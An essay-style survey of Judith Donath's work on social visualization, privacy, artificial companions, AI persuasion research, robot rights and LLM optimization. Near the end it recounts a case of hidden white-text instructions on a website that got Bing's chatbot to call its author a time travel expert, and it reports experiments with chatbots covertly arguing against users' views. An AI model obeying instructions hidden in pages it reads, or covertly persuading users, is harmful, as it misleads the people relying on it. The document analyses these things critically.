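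Even an accurate portrait can expose people. Xiong and Donath used only public messages, and they suggested using pseudonyms or omitting names for sensitive material. But a picture of a thousand public messages can reveal what no single message does, such as the hours someone keeps or whom they never answer. Donath had already conceded in 1995 that Visual Who could be "a marketeer's dream". But she argued that a community needs some information its members knowingly share, just as a town needs streets where people can see one another.

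One remedy is to let people choose what their portraits show, as Mycrocosm did. Donath and colleagues pointed out that people who control their own portraits often reveal little beyond their public image, which makes the portraits dull. A newcomer trying to judge a stranger would learn less from such a portrait than from one the stranger did not control.

### The Social Machine

Donath brought this work together in *The Social Machine* (2014). Its central claim, according to her web page for the book, is that interface designs "shape our appearance, transform our communication and influence our behavior". She asks designers to make online spaces innovative, legible and beneficial. Most of the systems above were meant to provide legibility, an idea she had taken from Kevin Lynch's work on cities.

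Making online conversation visible often depends on a metaphor, and Donath warns against taking metaphors too literally. At the book launch, according to Joho the Blog, she gave the example of email folders, which force users to put each message in one place, as if it were paper. Labels avoid this because a message can have several.

She also defended pseudonyms there. She reads product reviews but doesn't write them, partly because she doesn't want her opinion of a deodorant to come up when people search her name. A lasting pseudonym would let her write reviews without that worry. She accepted that pseudonyms can't guarantee anonymity and design can't guarantee privacy, but she said people should have spaces that are private enough for everyday purposes.

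In *Invisible Walls and All-Seeing Eyes*, a draft of her chapter on privacy and public space, Donath defines privacy as control over information about ourselves. She does not think more privacy is always better, since a completely private world would be lonely and lawless. In her view, the designer's job is to make clear which spaces are public, so that people can decide how to behave in them.

She then asks whether a discussion site should show who has read each message. Writers would probably become more careful if they could see a large audience of strangers. Readers might put off opening a friend's big news until they had time to reply, because the friend would see that they had read it and expect an answer. Donath concludes that the choice depends on whether people think they are taking part in a conversation, where an unseen reader is an eavesdropper, or reading a publication, where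 listing the readers is like a library handing over its borrowing records.

Her boldest example is a large office screen showing who emails whom, but not what they write. An employee secretly dating a colleague would think twice before using company email, and someone with a complaint about the boss might phone human resources instead of emailing. Donath accepts that the screen would have a chilling effect, but she considers this a benefit if the company already monitors email, because employees forget written notices and wrongly feel that their email is private. IAPP's *designing for the different kinds of publics* reports a keynote in which she made the same case, saying that people in public know they are being watched and can act accordingly, while people under surveillance often don't know.

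The argument that employees should know they are being monitored is persuasive, but the screen would do more than inform them. It would show the whole office that two people were writing to each other every night, which only management could see before. A company could give much of the same warning by showing the flow of email without names. Donath answers a different objection, that companies shouldn't monitor staff so closely in the first place, by saying they should then stop or limit the monitoring rather than leave people only vaguely aware of it. She is right, but employees rarely get to decide how much they are monitored.

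Reviewers liked the book but disagreed about its politics. In Science (2015), Jennifer Golbeck called it "eloquent, well organized, and thorough" but thought Donath valued beauty over usefulness. Golbeck had used some of the book's images in her classes as examples of "pretty but not very helpful" design, and she observed that an orderly spreadsheet is better for analyzing data. This is a fair criticism of the images as analytical tools, but Donath often wanted to give a quick impression of people, which a spreadsheet does badly. Golbeck also thought it naive to hope that better interfaces might solve trolling, since some trolls will carry on regardless. Donath's Usenet study supports this point, as at least one troll in it answered friendly reasoning with abuse.

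In Leonardo, Will Luers praised Donath for presenting the full ethical complexity of privacy and surveillance. He contrasted her aims with those of commercial sites, which he compared to landlords, and noted that data portraits raise problems of surveillance and control.

Roderic Crooks, reviewing the book in InterActions, thought it succeeded with designers but not as the manifesto for users that Donath had promised. He argued that a manifesto should provoke people to act, and hers kept appealing to compromise. In his view, she mentioned government surveillance and electronic waste as if they were accidents and avoided saying who would gain or lose from the changes she described. He also thought she was too loose about objectivity and accuracy when she discussed data portraits.

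Crooks quotes the book's answer to the first complaint, "Balance is the key". Donath means a balance between security and freedom, and between belonging to a community and being able to stand apart from it. The example of visible readers shows why she thinks so, since someone loses something with either choice. But this doesn't resolve Crooks's point about power, because users can't strike a balance if a company controls the interface and profits from a different one. Donath and colleagues had been more careful about objectivity in 2010, when they wrote that a computer can follow an objective procedure and still produce an inaccurate portrait of a person.

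### From prototype to platform

Visual Who, Loom and PeopleGarden made pictures from existing records and revealed real patterns that ordinary screens hid. Chat Circles showed that people can converse through an unfamiliar interface. These prototypes don't establish Donath's larger claim that such designs improve how people behave, because that requires comparing similar people with and without the design.

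The prototypes were also very small compared with commercial platforms. Visual Who's screen was nearly full at 700 names, and boyd and colleagues found that speed limited what they could draw. Many of the people in Visual Who worked together and had little reason to manipulate their place on the screen, but advertisers and spammers on a large platform would have a strong incentive to do so.

It is also unclear whether companies would want these designs. At the book launch, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab, asked Donath why progress was taking so long. She blamed the simplicity of the early web, which made it hard to design social spaces or give people identities, and companies' habit of imitating one another. Luers's harsher explanation is that Facebook wants people to post often and cares about what they post only as a place for ads. If he is right, a platform might reject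 a design that improved conversation if it also led people to post less.

A platform could test Donath's claim by giving some randomly chosen communities a visible audience or a hearing range and comparing their behavior with other communities' over several months. A university lab with a few dozen volunteers could learn much less because it would have few trolls and no advertisers.

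## Essays on artificial companions and generative AI

Donath's later essays are about machines that only seem to be someone, whereas the newsgroups and chat rooms she had studied nearly always had a person behind the words, even if that person was lying. In *How should we be thinking about machine learning and AI?*, she distinguished intelligence, the ability to solve complex problems and achieve goals, from sentience, the ability to feel. A self-driving car is intelligent in this sense and an abacus isn't, but neither feels anything. Her interest was in living with machines that appear to have feelings but don't.

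### AIBO and Alexa

Donath (2018) compared two artificial companions in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, a book chapter she wrote in 2017. One was AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for well over $1,000. In 1999, buyers in Japan bought a batch of 3,000 in 17 seconds. Its engineers gave it internal "emotional states", so it might offer its owner a paw one day and ignore them the next. They also made it react instantly to a loud noise but pause before some other responses, as if it were thinking.

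Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, knew that it was a machine, but many called it a member of the family. Sony discontinued the line in 2006 and stopped repairing the dogs in 2014. Private repair shops then kept them working with parts from "deceased" dogs, and in 2015 a Japanese temple held a funeral for 19 AIBOs.

Donath did not find it ridiculous that people became attached to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. She pointed out that people get attached to cars and kitchen knives, and that a Japanese festival gives thanks to broken sewing needles. But a needle has only the personality that someone imagines for it after years of use, while AIBO's engineers designed it to appear to have a mind, so its owner hardly had to imagine anything.

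Donath still considered AIBO innocent, because its makers only wanted people to like it and play with it. People who bought an AIBO also owned it. "You are not, however, Alexa's owner," she wrote of Amazon's voice assistant. "Alexa has customers." Like AIBO, Alexa encourages people to treat it as a companion, but it takes orders for the world's largest online retailer and adds each request to a record of what the household wants.

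The contrast is a little too simple, because AIBO's owners also depended on Sony, as they discovered when the spare parts ran out. But Sony wasn't using the dog to sell them things, which is the difference that matters for her argument.

Donath argued that once we think something has a mind, we assume it can judge us, so we try to make a good impression. She cited a 1996 experiment in which people answered questions about themselves, supposedly for career guidance. They presented themselves more favorably, and less honestly, to a screen with a human face and voice than to one with only text. She thought a companion we want to please could slowly influence us through its remarks and its choice of music or news, without ever making a sales pitch.

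We also judge strangers by signs such as a calm manner and a direct gaze. These signs are fairly reliable in people because they are connected to what a person feels. A robot's designer can copy them, so in a robot they are as easy to fake as the word "expert" in a forum signature. Appearance is also a poor guide to what a robot can do. People discuss secrets in front of a dog because they know it can't repeat them, but a robot kitten may be transmitting everything they say.

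Companies have a financial reason to use this power. AIBO was popular but cost so much to make that Sony didn't profit from it. In 1836 the French newspaper *La Presse* got around this kind of problem by selling advertisements, which let it cut its price and gain readers. Donath expected makers of household robots to do the same. She also imagined three friendly Alexas in a room, all fond of the same political candidate, glancing at one another in disappointment when you express a doubt.

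As evidence of how much Alexa might sell to its users, she cited a 2016 forecast that it could bring Amazon over $11 billion in revenue by 2020, including $7 billion from purchases made through the assistant. The business did worse than the forecast suggested. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's devices division, which also makes Kindles and Fire TVs, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. People mostly used Alexa for free things like music, timers and the weather, so having the device evidently wasn't enough to make them shop through it.

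### Slow persuasion

Researchers have since measured how well AI persuades people, mostly in text conversations about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with an AI system changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some of whom could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

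These results support Donath's general expectation that conversational machines would be persuasive, but they suggest a different reason, which has little to do with charm. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the advantage mainly to how much information AI systems could produce quickly. When they limited a system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that are even harder to reconcile with her account. Participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they believed an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't hold an opinion.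 Donath thought machines would influence us because we credit them with minds, but these participants gave way more easily to a partner they doubted could form or change an opinion.

Neither study involved a companion that people had grown fond of. Donath cited some evidence about social approval, a 2014 study of energy saving in which a fairly primitive robot persuaded people better with social feedback than with facts. Each explanation may be right in different settings.

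Her idea of slow persuasion has had a more direct test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

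| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective as two months of hints. Some of that effect would presumably wear off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the change remained after a month. At that rate, 8 or 9 of the 21 points would remain, still far more than one point.

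This is strong evidence against the idea that a hidden agenda works best when it works slowly, at least in politics. It is weaker evidence about a household companion. The chatbot could influence users only when an economic policy came up, whereas Donath's robot could choose which news to mention at breakfast. The chatbot argued with people, while her robot would let them guess its preferences and want to agree. Users also had the chatbot for eight weeks, not years, and nothing suggests that they cared what it thought of them. Someone's choice of salsa is also probably easier to influence than their view of an economic policy. The experiment should lower our estimate of the danger, but mostly for political opinions.

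There are other reasons to doubt that persuasive machines will change society as much as laboratory results suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of large effects outside studies, and Velez and colleagues note that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Donath worried mainly about manipulation, but most of the experiments measure persuasion.

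### Whether robots have rights

Donath argued against laws to protect machines that seem to feel in *Ethical Issues in Our Relationship with Artificial Entities*, a 2020 chapter in a handbook on the ethics of AI. People may want such laws if they come to love these machines. She uses "artificial entity" for a bot, robot or program built to interact as if it were sentient. In her view, only something that really is sentient can have a direct moral claim on us, meaning that we can wrong the thing itself. This includes a dog, because it can suffer, but not a robot dog that yelps when kicked.

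Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, had made the opposing case in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She observed that animal protection laws depend more on how people feel about a species than on its capacity to suffer. People respond to social robots in much the same way, so the law could protect robots on similar grounds. She also argued that people who get used to abusing lifelike robots may become crueler to living things, so society would have a reason to forbid the abuse even if the robots feel nothing.

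In *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, Donath described a child at a family gathering who ignores a grandmother to look after a Tamagotchi, a key-chain toy that "dies" if its owner neglects it. One parent might tell the child to put it away because it isn't real, while another might think the child is learning to care for others. Donath noted that compassion may grow stronger with practice, and she worried that throwing away a robot with pleading eyes could harden people. These are reasons to care about the effect on people, but they don't give the toy any rights.

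Her most original objection is that a robot's maker could define what counts as cruelty. A company decides what makes its robot cry, whereas an animal's cry is connected to its pain. If a company programmed a robot to whimper whenever its owner tried to cancel a subscription, a law that treated whimpering as a sign of mistreatment would protect the company's income. Legislators could write their own list of forbidden acts instead, but they would need a reason for their choices, and the robot's reactions are the obvious one.

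Some philosophers reject sentience as the test of moral standing. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, criticize theories that base moral standing on a property such as sentience or rationality, and look to relationships instead. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, make a practical argument that regulators cannot apply a rule based on sentience because nobody can verify it in a computer, although millions of people have formed lasting bonds with conversational AI. This is a real difficulty for Donath, but her objection about makers is even stronger against a relational test, since a company can design a product to produce the relationship that would earn the product protection.

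Donath saw a useful role for virtual therapists and did not want to get rid of artificial entities. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT professor who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, had been dismayed when people welcomed it as a therapist, because it mostly turned their own words into questions. The career-guidance experiment suggests that such a program has an advantage, because people may be franker with a plain screen than with anything that has a face. The danger is that a marketing system can ask the same questions. As Donath pointed out, a robot that asks how you feel may look the same whether it is designed to help you or to find your weaknesses.

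Deception is therefore part of the design of every artificial entity, but some deceptions are more harmful than others. AIBO's pauses created an illusion that its owners enjoyed and largely understood. Deception is worse when it hides whose interests the machine serves. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which even a harmless illusion would be wrong if it left owners unsure whether their robot could suffer.

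All of this assumes that the machines feel nothing, an assumption Donath stated in 2018. She declined to argue about whether machines might someday become conscious, since most people agreed that existing robots were not. There is less agreement now. In 2023, Schwitzgebel reported that some scientists and engineers thought, or at least hoped, that sentient AI was close. Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a review of 294 works, found widespread agreement among scholars that some artificial entities could deserve moral consideration in the future, "if not also the present". Scholars who write about robot rights are probably more open to them than most, so the review doesn't show what scientists in general believe.

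*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues for the rights of machines with a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. Such machines would have moral claims by Donath's test, so their existence would not refute her principle. The dispute would then be about which machines qualify. The designed displays she warns about would make that harder to settle, because a machine's cries would be poor evidence either way.

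### The end of the open web

In April 2024, Donath and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about chatbots as a source of information in *It's the End of the Web as We Know It*, an essay for The Atlantic. They warned that generative AI could destroy the web as a public resource. Schneier reposted the essay on his blog as *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*.

The essay starts with Google's search engine, which decides which pages people see but judges them by substitutes for quality, such as keywords and links from other sites. An industry called search-engine optimization, or SEO, grew up to help websites rank higher. Scammers hid popular keywords in their pages, and when Google began counting links, they built networks of fake sites that linked to one another. Many honest writers adapted too, padding their work after a rumor that Google favored pages where people spent more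 time. This may be why online recipes so often begin with the cook's memories.

Donath and Schneier predicted that search-engine optimization (SEO) would become large-language-model optimization (LLMO), which shapes material so that AI systems give answers that favor a client. A company would pay to have chatbots mention its brand, and a lobby group would pay to have them present its preferred facts on climate change. Readers would find this harder to notice than a bad search result because they would see one fluent answer instead of a list of sites to compare.

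One early example came from the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who put a note on his website, in white text on a white background, asking Microsoft's Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Bing's chatbot soon did so, though it later stopped. Donath and Schneier described this as manipulating training data, but the trick usually works when a chatbot looks up a page while answering. That makes it more worrying, because anyone with a website can try it without waiting for a company to train a new model.

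Donath and Schneier were more worried about the effect on writers. People searching for how to fix a headlight used to find someone's page or video, but a chatbot gives them the instructions directly, so the person who worked out the repair loses both the income and the audience. They thought many people would eventually stop publishing on the open web and share their work only with small private groups. Sites written by AI to influence other AI would replace that work, and future models would have less good human writing to learn from.

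They proposed remedies for three kinds of company:

- **Search engines** should connect writers with readers, and not keep people on their own pages with AI summaries.
- **Internet platforms** should pay human moderators and enforce copyright so that AI companies can't immediately absorb new work.
- **AI developers** should recognize that they need a healthy web for their own training data.

The last proposal is the weakest. All the developers would benefit from a healthy web, but each does best if the others show restraint while it takes whatever it can. A commenter on Schneier's blog called this "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Enforcing copyright is more promising because it doesn't rely on goodwill.

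In *Will GenAI Kill The Web?*, John Battelle doubted that an LLMO industry would appear. He agreed that it probably would if advertising paid for chatbots, as it had for search. But in 2024 AI companies were mainly selling subscriptions, and he argued that nobody would pay for a chatbot that "spouts manipulated garbage". He thought competition for subscribers might even help the web if it forced AI companies to share revenue with sites that supplied reliable material.

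Battelle makes a good point about incentives, but it mostly concerns how hard a company would fight manipulation. Riedl didn't need Microsoft's cooperation. A subscription service can be fooled too, and those who want to fool it have their own reasons to pay for the work. Consultants now openly sell it, often as "generative engine optimization".

Battelle also disagreed with Donath and Schneier about money. Both sides doubted that individual deals between AI companies and publishers could work for the whole web. Battelle wanted an automatic way of sharing revenue, though he admitted that nobody could yet tell how much a given site contributed to an answer. Donath and Schneier had already argued that most writers want to reach people rather than get paid, and that a model is no substitute for human readers.

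### Advertising and web traffic since then

Battelle hoped that subscriptions would keep advertising out of chatbots, but OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) credits them with helping to pay for the free version. *La Presse* offered its readers the same bargain, and Donath had predicted it for robots. In *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, OpenAI reported in October that over 100,000 advertisers had used the system, and told advertisers that they could reach people as they "decide what to buy". Battelle was half right about the funding, since subscriptions remain part of the business.

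The ads also use conversations as Donath expected. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, and advertisers bid for the space in an auction. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that this system is separate from the one that writes the replies. A sponsored placement beside an answer is much less deceptive than a trusted companion that has been told what to like. Donath was right that advertisers would pay for conversational AI, but these ads are not the hidden persuasion she feared, or LLMO, which means influencing the answer itself.

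A Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025 supports the essay's claim that AI summaries take readers away from writers. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1%. Google tends to show summaries for particular kinds of search, such as full questions, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. The study also didn't measure how many people will keep publishing for a smaller audience, which Donath and Schneier's prediction depends on.
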